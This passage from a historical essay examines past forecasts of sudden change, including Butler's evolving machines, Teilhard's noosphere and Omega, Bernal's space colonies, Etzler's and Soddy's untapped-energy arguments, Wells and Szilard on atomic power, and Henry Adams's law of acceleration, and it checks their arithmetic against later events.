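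Butler developed the argument further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines". Its imaginary writer answers the objection that machines are not conscious by observing that molluscs have little consciousness either. He suggests that conscious beings may have existed for twenty million years, while advanced machines are creatures of "the last five minutes". He then asks what machines might become in another twenty million years if they have come so far in a thousand.

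The treatise also deals with the objection that machines cannot breed. Red clover needs the bumble-bee to pollinate it, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and people could do the same job for machines. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of the idea of evolving machines, Taylor and Dorin point out that Butler went further and treated industry as a whole, rather than any single machine, as the thing that reproduces. An ant colony reproduces in a similar way, although most ants are sterile. One kind of machine makes the parts for another, and economic interest keeps people working to make them "breed better and better".

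One weakness of this argument is that if people keep only the machines that serve them, selection should produce better servants, just as shepherds get more docile sheep. Butler's answer was that a servant can become a master by becoming indispensable. The *Erewhon* treatise points out that many people would die if all machines vanished at once, so those people already have to keep the machines running, whatever they would prefer. This is a good argument that people depend on machines, but it does not show that machines would acquire aims of their own. Nor does dependence show that machines would rule people, since people also depend on wheat without being ruled by it.

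### Satire, and an opposite argument

In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, Butler recalled that the first edition of *Erewhon* had sold out in about three weeks, which he credited mainly to early praise in the *Pall Mall Gazette* and the *Spectator*. Some reviewers thought the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in his *Preface to Second Edition*, writing that few things would be "more distasteful" to him than laughing at Darwin. He hinted that he had a different book in mind, one that misused analogy in a plausible way, and was surprised that no reviewer had guessed it. In a letter to Darwin, he identified the book as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler.

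Butler returned to the subject too often for it to have been only a joke. If he had meant the chapters only to show how far a bad analogy can take a reader, he would hardly have been forecasting at all. By his own account of how *Erewhon* came about, he rewrote and enlarged the 1863 letter for a London paper, the *Reasoner*, in 1865. It came out on 1 July. On 29 July the *Press* printed another article by him, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken meditation"), which argued the opposite.

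There Butler called it a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect them to triumph, as "a previous correspondent" had done, without mentioning that he was that correspondent. He now wrote that machines are limbs that people add to their bodies. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people can own at once. Because people can invent limbs and hand them down, while other animals have to wait for their bodies to change, human physical powers change more with every century. Without such limbs, he argued, people would have become as fixed in their habits as ants and bees.

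This view also forecasts acceleration, and is arguably better because it doesn't require machines to have a will. Butler concluded that if possessions are limbs, a rich man who can cross the world by steamer is a more highly organised creature than a poor man who cannot, and the difference between them is greater than any between the supposed races of mankind. He called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. Butler said this second view led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he believed "quite sound".

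The two articles apply the same theory of evolution to the same machines, but differ on where an organism ends. People are breeding their successors if a steamship counts as a separate creature, but are themselves growing if it counts as part of its passenger. Darwin's theory does not settle which description to use, so the analogy alone cannot show whether humanity will lose its place or extend its powers.

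*Darwin Among the Machines*, a 1935 retrospective article in The Press, ranked Butler's 1863 letter as the most notable of his contributions to the newspaper.

### Machines that breed without people

Several writers tried to describe how machines could evolve without people. Taylor and Dorin describe a talk that the young Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, gave to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. Marshall imagined a machine whose brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. A band tightened whenever the two wheels it joined turned together, so the machine learned by association. It could also make slightly different copies of itself, and those that found fuel most easily would last longest. This is natural selection in the strict sense, because no human buyer chooses among the machines. The talk had a tiny audience, and no one published it until 1994.

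The novelist George Eliot took up similar ideas in 1879. In her dialogue "Shadows of the Coming Race", a character fears machines that reproduce. When he has to explain where these fears come from, he says they seem to be flying about in the air "with other germs". Butler thought she had copied the ideas from *Erewhon*.

Later fiction added a step missing from Butler's argument, in which machines design their own successors. In S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), machines design their own offspring. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), they design a superior machine to repel an invasion, which starts further rounds of design until only the last machine survives. Campbell's plot is close to the intelligence explosion that Good named 33 years later. Neither story includes an argument that such machines are possible.

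Von Neumann did give an argument, in lectures on automata (machines that follow rules) at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes. A machine tool usually makes things simpler than itself, so a line of machines making machines should get simpler with each generation. Yet living things have produced descendants more complex than themselves. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical size make only simpler ones, while above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton making others of greater complexity and "higher potentialities". This threshold would explain why a long period of slow improvement could end abruptly. He did not say how far existing machines were from it.

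### The noosphere

Butler had added a mechanical kingdom to the mineral, vegetable and animal ones. In the 1920s, three scholars who met in Paris added a layer of thought to the Earth's layers of rock, water, air and life. They were Teilhard de Chardin, the philosopher Édouard Le Roy and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who had come from Russia to lecture. They called this layer the "noosphere", from the Greek for mind. Teilhard used the word in his essays of the period, Le Roy put it into print in 1927, and Vernadsky adopted it from them.

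Vernadsky meant something physical by "noosphere". He had already argued that living things are a geological force, which makes the oxygen in the air and moves huge quantities of matter through the soil and sea. In *The Biosphere and the Noosphere*, published in *American Scientist* in January 1945, the month he died, he argued that human thought and labour had also become such a force. His evidence included the bulk production of pure aluminium, a metal that in nature almost always occurs in compounds.

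Vernadsky cited the American geologist James Dwight Dana to show that this was more than an accident of recent history. Dana had noticed that the most advanced nervous systems become more elaborate over geological time. Vernadsky held that this growth may pause but never reverses. That is roughly true of the most complex animal alive at any time, but it is not true of every line of descent. Myxozoans, for example, are microscopic parasites of fish that descend from relatives of the jellyfish and have lost their nervous system entirely.

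Vernadsky forecast that humanity would become a single whole and rebuild the biosphere in its own interest. Writing during the Second World War, he expected democracy to win because its ideals agreed with the course of nature. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson helped to bring the essay to American readers, but few people outside the Soviet Union knew Vernadsky's work until decades later. The essay's factual claims have held up well, and many geologists now treat human activity as a force that leaves its own mark in the rocks. Its political forecast has held up badly, because people have gained great power over the planet without a common government or plan. Vernadsky described a transition already under way and did not say when it would be complete.

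### Teilhard's argument for Omega

Teilhard did expect such a point. He had worked on the fossils of Peking Man, and he wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, in Peking between 1938 and 1940. Its argument rests on a claimed law that consciousness increases with complexity. Teilhard believed that even atoms have a faint inner life, which becomes stronger in cells and animals as simpler parts combine into more complex arrangements.

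Teilhard thought that slow growth of this kind could produce a sudden change. He compared the animal mind just before human thought appeared to water close to boiling, which needs only a little more heat to turn into steam. He also used the image of a cone, whose cross-sections shrink steadily towards the top until the surface becomes a point at the tip. In his account, life had crossed one threshold when cells first formed and another when an animal became able to reflect on its own thoughts. He proposed that humanity as a whole was approaching a third.

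In Teilhard's account, the pressure to converge comes from the shape of the Earth. Most groups of animals split into separate species as they spread out. Human beings spread too, but on a closed sphere they eventually run into one another, and their numbers keep rising. Railways, newspapers and radio bring them closer still. Teilhard argued that because people can marry, trade and exchange ideas across every boundary, this crowding makes them converge where other animals would have diverged. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947) he compared the result to a brain shared by all humanity. He counted the new electronic computers among its organs and expected them to speed up thought.

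Teilhard called the end of this convergence Omega, a critical point at which the noosphere reaches its greatest complexity and unity and breaks free of its material base. He insisted that individuals would not dissolve into it, because the closest unions, such as love, make people more fully themselves. He also argued that Omega must in some sense exist already, since a purely future goal could neither attract people now nor outlast the physical decay of the universe. At this stage he identified Omega with God.

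The earlier steps of his argument can be checked. In 1940 the world had about 15 people per square kilometre of land, and it now has about 55, so crowding has increased as he expected. The pressure is easing, however. Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent, and United Nations demographers expect the population to peak within this century, which would complete an S-curve. Communication has advanced much further than he could have known, and most people can now reach one another in seconds. But contact has not brought the unity he predicted. It also gives people more opportunities to quarrel, and his account of crowding does not explain why agreement should prevail.

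Teilhard partly admitted this by allowing for a second ending, in which good and evil both intensify and humanity divides over whether to accept Omega. He gave no date for either ending and thought an immense stretch of time still lay ahead.

### The Church, Medawar and Dobzhansky

Few contemporaries could respond to any of this, because the Church kept most of it out of print. In the mid-1920s Teilhard's Jesuit superiors removed him from his teaching post in Paris over a private note on original sin, and he spent much of the next twenty years in China. Rome refused permission to publish *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1944, and he went there in 1948 to ask again, without success. He could still publish technical papers, and a Belgian Catholic journal printed the 1947 essay, but his larger works circulated as typed copies among friends. He obeyed the restrictions and left his manuscripts to his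 secretary, which allowed publication to begin soon after his death in 1955. In 1962 the Vatican's doctrinal office warned Catholic teachers of serious errors in his works.

The biologist Julian Huxley wrote an admiring introduction to the English edition of 1959. Two years later Peter Medawar, an immunologist who had just won a Nobel Prize, reviewed the book harshly in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Teilhard had asked readers to judge the book as a scientific treatise, but Medawar found no testable argument in it. He accused Teilhard of using words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors while relying on the authority of their exact meanings. In the review's best-known line, he excused Teilhard of dishonesty only because he had first "taken great pains to deceive himself".

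Theodosius Dobzhansky, a leading twentieth-century geneticist, defended Teilhard in *The Biology of Ultimate Concern* (1967). He granted that Teilhard's book is not purely science and read it as an attempt to join science to metaphysics and religious belief. He also thought Teilhard was better on biology than his critics allowed. He considered Teilhard's description of evolution as a "groping" that tries everything, and so finds what works, a fair picture of natural selection.

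The defence supports the book but undermines its forecast. Medawar's complaint about "energy" bears on the forecast because Teilhard divided energy into a physical kind and a spiritual kind that drives things towards greater complexity, and nobody can measure the second. Without a measurement, we can't tell whether humanity is near the boiling point. If Omega belongs to the book's religious side, as Dobzhansky's reading implies, it is an article of faith, although the account of crowding that accompanies it is respectable.

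### Bernal's two species

J. D. Bernal, a British pioneer of crystallography who was becoming a Marxist, published a secular version of Teilhard's idea in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), before Teilhard began his book. The three enemies of the title are physical nature, the body, and human desires and fears. Teilhard was writing mostly for private readers at the time, and the two men probably did not borrow from each other.

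Bernal began by warning that people had never learned to separate "the future of desire and the future of fate". To predict the second, he extrapolated from existing techniques. Taylor and Dorin summarise his plan for space colonies, hollow globes about ten miles across with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants each. A globe would capture sunlight, recycle its waste and build more globes out of asteroids. As the globes multiplied, Darwinian competition for light and raw material would drive some of them out of the solar system.

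Bernal also expected people to replace one organ after another with mechanical parts. This resembles Butler's idea in "Lucubratio Ebria", except that the mechanical limbs would be permanently attached. In the chapter on how these changes combine, Bernal pictured brains linked by something like radio, with sense organs far away in space. These brains could take in years or centuries as a single present. Such close contact would weaken the boundary between selves. He asked whether the linked minds would merge until only one intelligence remained, an idea very close to Teilhard's convergence, but thought the distances of space made many rival minds more likely.

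Bernal did not expect all of humanity to take part. When fish gave rise to land animals, he observed, more fish stayed in the sea than left it. He thought past aristocracies had failed to become a separate kind of human being because they differed only superficially from everyone else and did not keep advancing, whereas scientists with altered bodies would differ deeply and keep changing. He guessed that these scientists and those who thought like them would make up about ten per cent of the world's population. The rest, well fed and free, might leave them alone until it was too late to interfere.

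Bernal acknowledged that scientists could not easily cut themselves off from the rest of humanity, because science needs factories, technicians and a steady supply of talent from the whole population. Scientists are also emotionally attached to other people and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning them. But he argued that these ties would weaken with time, while scientific institutions grew richer and harder for outsiders to understand. After the separation, the new species might reduce the numbers of the old in self-defence, or it might move into space and leave the Earth as a "human zoo", run so well that its inhabitants would not notice they were in one.

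Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of coming true. Forecasters of his time rarely gave probabilities, but he set no deadline, so no date can refute the forecast. His political forecast is easier to judge. He thought that scientific institutions might gradually become the government of a Soviet state once it was safe from attack. But in 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Bernal defended Lysenko.

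Taylor and Dorin quote the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who called the book "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made". *Red Scientist*, a Verso Books essay on Bernal's life, is less friendly. Bernal's executors kept much of the material on his private life out of the archives for fifty years. The essay calls it ironic that this left a public man without a body, as in the future he had imagined.

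### A direction without a date

An analogy with evolution can give a reason to expect change in a particular direction if the thing varies, passes on its variations and faces selection. Machines meet these conditions fairly well, with buyers and engineers doing the selecting, and they have become more capable. Humanity as a whole meets them badly because there is only one humanity. Teilhard's noosphere therefore has no rivals and leaves no offspring, so he had to rely on a law of complexity instead.

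Even in biology, an evolutionary argument can give the direction and conditions of a change without giving a date. Darwin once wrote that he saw no difficulty in natural selection turning a race of bears into a creature "as monstrous as a whale", given a constant supply of insects to eat and no better-adapted competitors. He could not have said how many years this would take, because his theory does not specify how fast useful variations appear.

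Butler's comparison of speeds has the same gap. Suppose that machines have a thousandth of human ability. If they gain another thousandth every century, they will match humans after almost 100,000 years. If their ability doubles every century, they will do so in just under 1,000. Butler had observed only that machines were improving far faster than animals, which is true in both cases.

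## Arguments from untapped energy: Etzler, Soddy and Wells

Butler's machines needed power, and other forecasters started from that need. They estimated how much energy nature holds in reserve, compared it with the little that people used, and concluded that life would change abruptly once someone found a way to tap the reserve. This argument works without a rising trend, because a reserve can go unused for thousands of years and then become available within a single year. But the reserve must be cheap to tap as well as large, and there must be a reason to think that plentiful energy would remake society.

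### Etzler's ten-year paradise

John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who had emigrated to the United States, published *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men without Labor* in Pittsburgh in 1833. The London edition of 1836 opens with a promise to show how people could create a paradise within ten years. Everyone would live in a palace without working or paying. Machines would level mountains, drain swamps and propel floating islands that carried gardens and thousands of families. People would live far longer and rise to "a far higher scale of beings".

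Etzler warned readers not to confuse this with perpetual motion. He wrote that no machine can create power and that machines are only tools. But he thought people can always devise a tool once they have the power to drive it, so the only serious question was how much power is available in nature.

Etzler's main estimate concerned the wind. He used Dutch windmills and sailing ships to work out that 100 square feet of sail facing the wind yields one horsepower on average. The largest ships carried sails 200 feet high, so he imagined a fence of sails that high and a mile long. Rounding the mile to 5,000 feet gave an area of 1,000,000 square feet and a power of 10,000 horsepower. He counted a horse as ten men and doubled the result because men rest for half the day, which gave 200,000 men. One such fence for each of the Earth's 200 million square miles, including the sea, would do the work of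 40 trillion men. About 500 million people were fit to work, so the wind could do 80,000 times as much as all of them together.

Etzler's multiplication is correct, and the starting figure is reasonable. One horsepower per 100 square feet is about 80 watts per square metre, a plausible yield for a windy site. The mistake is extending that yield over the globe. At 7.46 million watts each, 200 million fences would deliver about 1,500 trillion watts, but the Sun's heat puts only about 1,000 trillion watts into all the winds of the atmosphere, at every height. Each row of fences would slow the air for the rows behind it, but Etzler assumed that the wind would be back at full strength a mile behind each fence.

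His conclusion holds despite this mistake. He thought an eighth of the total would be ample, and that is still more than nine times the roughly 20 trillion watts humanity uses today, although taking that much would noticeably weaken the winds. He left out the cost of the sails. His fences contain 200,000 square feet of sail for each of the billion people then alive, so even an eighth of them would require 25,000 square feet per person.

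Etzler's other estimates are weaker. He estimated that the tides along the United States coast have the power of 72 billion men, assuming a ten-foot tide for a hundred miles out to sea. That is about 2 trillion watts, more than half of what the Moon and Sun supply to all the tides in the world. He also calculated that waves have thousands of times more power than the wind that raises them, after writing that they generally cannot have more.

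Etzler gave no total for sunshine, although it is by far the largest of the energy sources he described. He proposed rows of flat mirrors that would reflect sunlight onto one boiler to make steam. To keep machines running in calm weather, he planned to use wind to pump water up to a pond, then release it onto a wheel when needed. Engineers now use both methods, in solar towers and in pumped-storage power stations.

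### The conditions, and the source of the date

Etzler thought that private owners should not introduce the machines, because one machine with a few attendants could supply thousands of families. Wages would then fall almost to nothing, and violence would follow. The government could introduce them, but only after the public understood the plan. He therefore proposed an association open to rich and poor, with shares that cost no more than a lottery ticket. It would need $200,000 to $300,000 to build a first community of 3,000 or 4,000 people.

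Etzler based the ten years on an assumption about how fast the machines would multiply. He supposed that after a year of preparation, one man with one machine would do the work of 1,000 men, worth $200,000 a year. The machine would also make the parts for nine more like it. There would be ten machines in the third year, 100 in the fourth, 1,000 in the fifth and, at the same rate, 100 million in the tenth. If the number only doubled each year, going from one machine to 100 million would take almost 27 years instead of eight.

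This is exponential growth with a doubling time of less than four months, and Etzler had no working machine on which to measure that rate. His estimate of wind power takes up much more of his argument but has no bearing on the date, because the amount of energy available limits how far growth can go, not how soon it gets there.

Etzler also wrote that if paradise did not arrive in ten years, only ignorance, prejudice and "dull adherence to custom" would be to blame. He had made everything depend on people joining the association, so a missed deadline could not count as evidence against his calculations.

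### Thoreau's review and the Venezuelan settlement

The American writer Henry David Thoreau reviewed a later English edition in the *United States Magazine, and Democratic Review* in November 1843, according to Digital Thoreau's *A Note on the Text*. The deadline had passed by then. In his review, *Paradise (to be) Regained*, Thoreau wrote that there were "no signs of Eden yet" because the funds to begin were lacking.

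Thoreau enjoyed the book more than this suggests. He said it had enlarged his ideas, and he called the wind "a Niagara in the air", which people used only to turn a few mills and blow a few ships about. He doubted some of the arithmetic, and suspected that a loaded wagon with a sail ten feet square would not travel as far in a year as a horse could pull it. He also noticed that the figure for the waves was impossible.

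Thoreau saw two main difficulties. The first was building machines that worked, since Etzler had left their description to a sequel that Thoreau could not find. The second was persuading people to do the work, which Thoreau thought "infinitely harder" and which might stretch Etzler's ten years to ten thousand. Thoreau also objected to the goal, because Etzler offered only comfort and pleasure. Thoreau held that a moral reform had to come first and would make the rest unnecessary.

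Thoreau was right about the machines and the delay, but events have not supported his larger claim that machinery and co-operation cannot make any really important work easier. Farm machinery has since made it easier to grow food. Wind and sunshine now supply more than a seventh of the world's electricity. This happened in less than two centuries, through cheaper equipment and government support rather than moral reform.

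Etzler was already looking for backers elsewhere. In a letter of 9 November 1843, reproduced in Libertarian Labyrinth's *John Adolphus Etzler and Andreas Bernardus Smolnikar*, he announced that he was leaving New York for England, where he had been invited to put his inventions into practice. He and his associate Conrad Stollmeyer founded the Tropical Emigration Society there in 1844. It sold cheap shares, largely to working people, and from 1845 it sent settlers to the coast of Venezuela, where the sun was strong and the winters warm. The settlers found almost nothing ready for them. Fever killed many, and most of the survivors scattered, some to Trinidad.

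Etzler's belief that small shareholders could finance and organise the change failed badly in the Venezuelan disaster. The disaster did not test his estimates of natural power, because his great wind and tide machines never ran there.

### Soddy's bottle of uranium

The energy of wind and tide is spread thinly over the globe, so Etzler needed a lot of sail. At the end of the nineteenth century physicists found an extraordinarily concentrated reserve in certain elements, including uranium and the newly discovered radium, which give off energy year after year without fuel. The discovery shook Henry Adams's confidence in the science he had grown up with. In 1902 and 1903 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy explained that the energy is released when atoms of these elements break up by themselves, throw out particles and turn into atoms of other elements.

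Soddy set out the consequences for a general audience in *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), a book based on his lectures in Glasgow. He showed his listeners half a grain (about 0.03 grams) of radium bromide that he had owned for four years. In that time it had given out some 70,000 calories, nearly 300 times the 250 or so that the same weight of coal gives when burned. It was still as active as ever.

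Soddy then argued that radium seems remarkable only because it breaks up quickly, over a few thousand years. Uranium turns into radium, so it must contain all of radium's energy and more, but it releases that energy over billions of years. He held up a bottle of about 14 ounces of uranium, worth about a pound sterling, and told his audience that the uranium contained as much energy as 900 tons of coal.

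That figure rests on his statement that radium gives out about two million times as much energy as coal, which his own data do not support. In an earlier chapter he calculated that a grain of radium gives out 50,000 calories a year and that 1/2,500 of it breaks up annually. Its total is therefore 125 million calories, or 250,000 times the 500 calories from a grain of coal. Modern measurements put the ratio at nearly half a million. The larger number spread further, and The Spectator (1909) repeated it in a review of the book. The error hardly affects Soddy's case, because a fuel with 250,000 times the energy of coal would still have been astonishing.

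A more serious problem was that nobody could speed up the process. Soddy admitted that energy released over a thousand million years is "practically valueless". To release it at will, people would have to break up atoms artificially, which meant transmuting one element into another, as the alchemists had tried to do. Soddy thought that the energy from making gold out of a heavier element would be worth far more than the gold.

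Soddy compared his contemporaries to people who had seen forest fires but did not know how to light a fire. He warned that civilisation was using up its coal and would end unless another source of energy replaced it. He considered the struggle for existence to be fundamentally a struggle for energy, so he thought a limitless supply would end the conditions under which humanity had evolved. He wrote that people with this power could "make the whole world one smiling Garden of Eden", in a passage about a lost race that he imagined might once have mastered transmutation and then destroyed its own civilisation through a single mistake.

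Soddy was more careful than Etzler about the date. He wrote that there was no hint of how to begin, and that success was no doubt "far off". He described a threshold and life beyond it, but did not estimate when people would cross it.

Soddy overestimated how much matter could serve as fuel. He inferred from the chemical likeness between radium and ordinary elements such as barium that all matter probably holds a similar store of energy. Physicists later found that only heavy nuclei release energy when they split, while light ones release it when they join. Nuclei near iron in weight don't release energy either way, so most of the rock and metal around us is useless as atomic fuel.

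### Wells puts a year on it

H. G. Wells supplied the missing date in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). He dedicated it to Soddy's book and acknowledged that long passages came from the book's eleventh chapter. Early in the novel, a Professor Rufus lectures in Edinburgh with a bottle of uranium in front of him. Rufus repeats Soddy's comparison with fire and his vision of a new Eden, but lowers the energy in the bottle to that of 160 tons of coal. Modern figures put the energy from the natural decay of that much uranium at about 250 tons of coal, so Wells's figure was closer than Soddy's.

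In the novel, a chemist named Holsten solves the problem in 1933. He makes a speck of bismuth explode into a radioactive gas, which decays within a week and leaves gold. Minor difficulties delay practical use by another twenty years. According to Standard Ebooks' summary of *The World Set Free*, cheap atomic energy then throws masses of people out of work, and the great powers go to war. Aircraft drop atomic bombs on the world's cities. The surviving rulers meet at Brissago, in Switzerland, give up their separate sovereignty and rebuild the world as one state.

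Wells did not calculate the year 1933 for Holsten's success. He wrote that it came little more than a quarter of a century after the discovery of radioactivity, but that discovery dates from 1896, 37 years earlier. In a preface of 1921 he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and said he had delayed the war until 1956 partly to give the chemist time. He added that even 2056 might not be too late a date for the release of atomic energy.

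### From Szilard's idea to the bomb

On 12 September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read in a London newspaper report that Rutherford had dismissed talk of large-scale atomic power as moonshine in a speech. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Szilard thought of a workable mechanism for releasing it that day. Physicists had discovered the neutron the year before. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron broke up and released two, those two could break up two more nuclei and release four, and so on, in what Szilard called a chain reaction. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium.

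The striking match with Wells's year is weaker than it looks, because Holsten performed a successful experiment, while Szilard had an idea and did not know of any element that would behave as it required. He patented it anyway. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he wanted to keep the patent secret because he had read Wells and so knew what a chain reaction would mean. Wells thus affected how Szilard handled the idea, but the physics was Szilard's own.

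By December 1938 Szilard had lost hope and written to withdraw the patent. That month the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium struck by neutrons produces barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process physicists soon named fission. On 26 January 1939 Szilard sent a telegram to reinstate the patent. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

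| Event | In the novel | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds how to release atomic energy | 1933 | Chain reaction conceived 1933, fission found 1938 |
| Controlled release works | 1933, on a tiny scale | 1942 |
| Atomic bombs fall on cities | 1956 | 1945 |
| Atomic power enters practical use | About 1953 | First supply to an electricity grid, 1954 |
| States merge under a world government | After the war | Has not happened |

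As a technological forecast this is very good, and would be even if every date were ten years out. Soddy and Wells were right that the energy existed, that people could release it deliberately, and that a small mass could power or destroy a city. They were wrong about the method. Both imagined speeding up natural radioactive decay, which nobody has done on a useful scale. Fission, a different process, releases about four times as much energy from the same uranium. Splitting every uranium atom in Soddy's bottle would yield as much heat as about 1,000 tons of coal, so his inflated figure was nearly right for fission, which he did not know about.

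The forecast of a remade society failed. Wells considered the novel's main thesis to be that scientific knowledge had made separate sovereign states impossible. In 1921, when the League of Nations was the only step toward world government to have come out of the First World War, he suggested that the disaster had perhaps not been vast or swift enough. The atomic bombs of 1945 tested the thesis more directly. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the two countries built up rival arsenals. The nine states that now have nuclear weapons all remain sovereign.

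Atomic energy did not end scarcity either. Nuclear power stations supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, and they have not caused the mass unemployment in Wells's story. Uranium is cheap for the energy it contains, but reactors are expensive to build and run safely, so the electricity is not close to free. Etzler had also overlooked the cost of equipment when he estimated the power of the wind but left out the cost of the sails.

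Soddy's deeper premise, that the struggle for existence is a struggle for energy, has held up somewhat better. The average person now uses energy at a rate of about 2,400 watts, more than forty times the output of the labourer in Etzler's tide calculation. People in rich countries have many of the things Etzler promised, including heated rooms, fast travel and much longer lives. They still have to work, though, and these gains came gradually, mostly from coal, oil and gas.

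## Arguments from measured growth: coal, inventions and speed records

Etzler and Soddy estimated how much energy nature holds. Henry Adams instead used coal output to estimate how fast people's energy use was growing. Other writers tried to measure progress by counting inventions or collecting speed records. A measured trend gives a rate of growth that later readers can compare with what happened. The difficulty is choosing what to measure, which is much harder for inventions than for coal.

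### Henry Adams and a science of history

Adams (1838–1918) came from a family that had produced two American presidents. He spent the Civil War in London as secretary to his father, the American minister there, and later taught history at Harvard. His nine-volume *History of the United States of America* (1889–91) set a high standard for archival research.

In *The Tendency of History*, an 1894 letter to the American Historical Association, Adams wrote that most serious historians since Darwin had felt close to a law that would explain all of history. He thought another fifty years of progress at the same rate would make history a science, which would have to determine society's path "with mathematical certainty". Adams dreaded this because any such path would go against the interests of the Church, the state, property or labour, and he expected those who lost out to resist.

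Ten years later he proposed such a law himself, in the closing chapters of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams* (Adams, 1906). He wrote about himself in the third person and presented his life as a long failure to get an education that fitted his times. He had grown up among people with eighteenth-century habits of mind, but before he was six he had seen the arrival of the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and photography. His theory of history was partly an explanation of why his schooling had been so little use.

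### Six doublings of coal power

In the chapter *A Law of Acceleration*, dated 1904, Adams looked for one quantity that could represent social progress. He chose coal because nineteenth-century society already measured its progress by it. He roughly estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every decade from 1840 to 1900. This estimate included gains in efficiency as well as tonnage, since he believed that engines in 1900 got three to four times as much power from a ton of coal as engines in 1840.

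Adams's claim of a doubling every ten years implies 64-fold growth over sixty years. By modern estimates, coal output grew about sixteenfold over the same period, doubling every fifteen years. If each ton also came to yield four times as much power, total power grew 64-fold, as Adams claimed. If each ton came to yield three times as much, total power grew 48-fold, doubling every 10.7 years.

*Exponential Technology Improvements*, a web page that uses data from the Canadian engineer Grant Walker, shows an exponential rise in the efficiency of coal-fired engines, which supports the idea of a steady gain. But people also burned much of their coal in hearths and furnaces, which did not improve as much. Adams's figure is therefore reasonable for engines but somewhat too high for coal as a whole.

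Adams's ocean steamer is a weaker example of doubling every ten years. He started with a passenger ship of 30,000 horsepower in 1905. Halving this figure for every ten years back to 1835, seven times in all, gave him 234 horsepower, which he called accurate enough for his purposes. But he calculated that figure from his law, so it is not evidence for the law. The *Great Western*, which began regular Atlantic crossings in 1838, had engines of about 750 horsepower. Growth from 750 to 30,000 in 67 years means a doubling every twelve or thirteen years.

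Horsepower is also a doubtful measure of progress in ships, because it rises whenever owners order larger ones. For the same reason, the American engineer Lienhard (1979) left out quantities such as turbine capacity when he measured rates of technological improvement.

Adams had less and less evidence as he extended the law. He could find no figures for the intensity of heat, so he assumed "for convenience" that it had grown at the same rate as the volume. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, and he tentatively carried that rate back to 1400. He thought the exact period mattered little once people admitted the acceleration. But it matters a good deal, because a doubling time that falls from 50 years to 10 means growth is faster than exponential, though two guessed rates are not enough to tell whether that growth is hyperbolic.

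He also offered a "formula of squares", in which the force in each century is the square of the force in the one before. Starting from 2, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The number of doublings per century doubles, so growth is double exponential and stays finite at every date. Adams treated the choice of formula as a matter of convenience, but the formulas give very different forecasts. If power grew 1,024-fold in the nineteenth century, ten-year doublings would give another 1,024-fold increase in the twentieth, while squaring would give an increase of more than a millionfold.

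Squaring is also defective because the result depends on the unit. A force measured as ten small units becomes 100 in the next century, but the same force measured as one large unit stays at 1 for ever. Adams used squares again in his later rule of phase, applying them to the lengths of historical periods.

### A mind that would need to jump

Adams concluded that at the rate of progress since 1800, every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power" and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. His law does not imply "unlimited" power, because ten doublings give a large but finite increase.

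Adams's forecast of a sudden change depends on a limit outside the growth formula, the human mind, just as the lilies in Kurzweil's example are limited by the edge of the pond. He thought that the complexity of knowledge was doubling along with coal, and that the average mind could already no longer keep up with it by 1850. Another generation of this growth would require "a new social mind". He compared thought to salt in a solution, which must at some point enter a new phase with new laws. He wrote that the mind had always adapted before and that nothing proved it would now fail, "but it would need to jump".

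This is a clearer forecast of a sudden transition than anything in Condorcet or Korzybski. Adams was much less sure what would follow the transition, and considered several analogies, in all of which the acceleration stops. His favourite was a comet, which moves fastest at its closest point to the Sun and slows down as it flies off again. He also considered a meteor that burns up in the atmosphere, an explosive that soon comes to rest, and a plant that grows along an S-curve until it reaches its natural limit.

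The weak step in Adams's argument is the claim that knowledge was outgrowing the mind, since he had figures for coal but none for mental capacity. He also overlooked the division of labour, which lets a society use far more knowledge than any of its members can understand. Condorcet's observation that knowledge becomes more compact as it grows also weakens the claim.

One of his guesses about the future mind was fairly accurate. He expected the new American to have to "think in contradictions", and by the late 1920s physicists were describing light and electrons as both waves and particles, though this took long training rather than a different kind of brain.

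### The deadlines of 1935 and 2000

In the final chapter of the *Education*, Adams wrote that his theory, if it measured anything, would "verify or disprove itself within thirty years", or by about 1935. He added that by 1950 a mathematician should be able to plot the orbit of the human race as accurately as that of the November meteors. The comparison was unfortunate because astronomers had predicted a great storm of those meteors for 1899 and it did not occur.

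Under Adams's law, useful power should have grown eightfold between 1905 and 1935. World consumption of coal, oil and gas had less than doubled, partly because of the First World War and the Depression, but American power stations were getting three or four times as much electricity from a ton of coal. Even if every engine and furnace in the world had improved that much, which they had not, useful power would have grown only five- to sevenfold. Growth was therefore already behind the law by Adams's own deadline, though an admirer could still have blamed the shortfall on a bad decade.

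By 2000 there was no such excuse:

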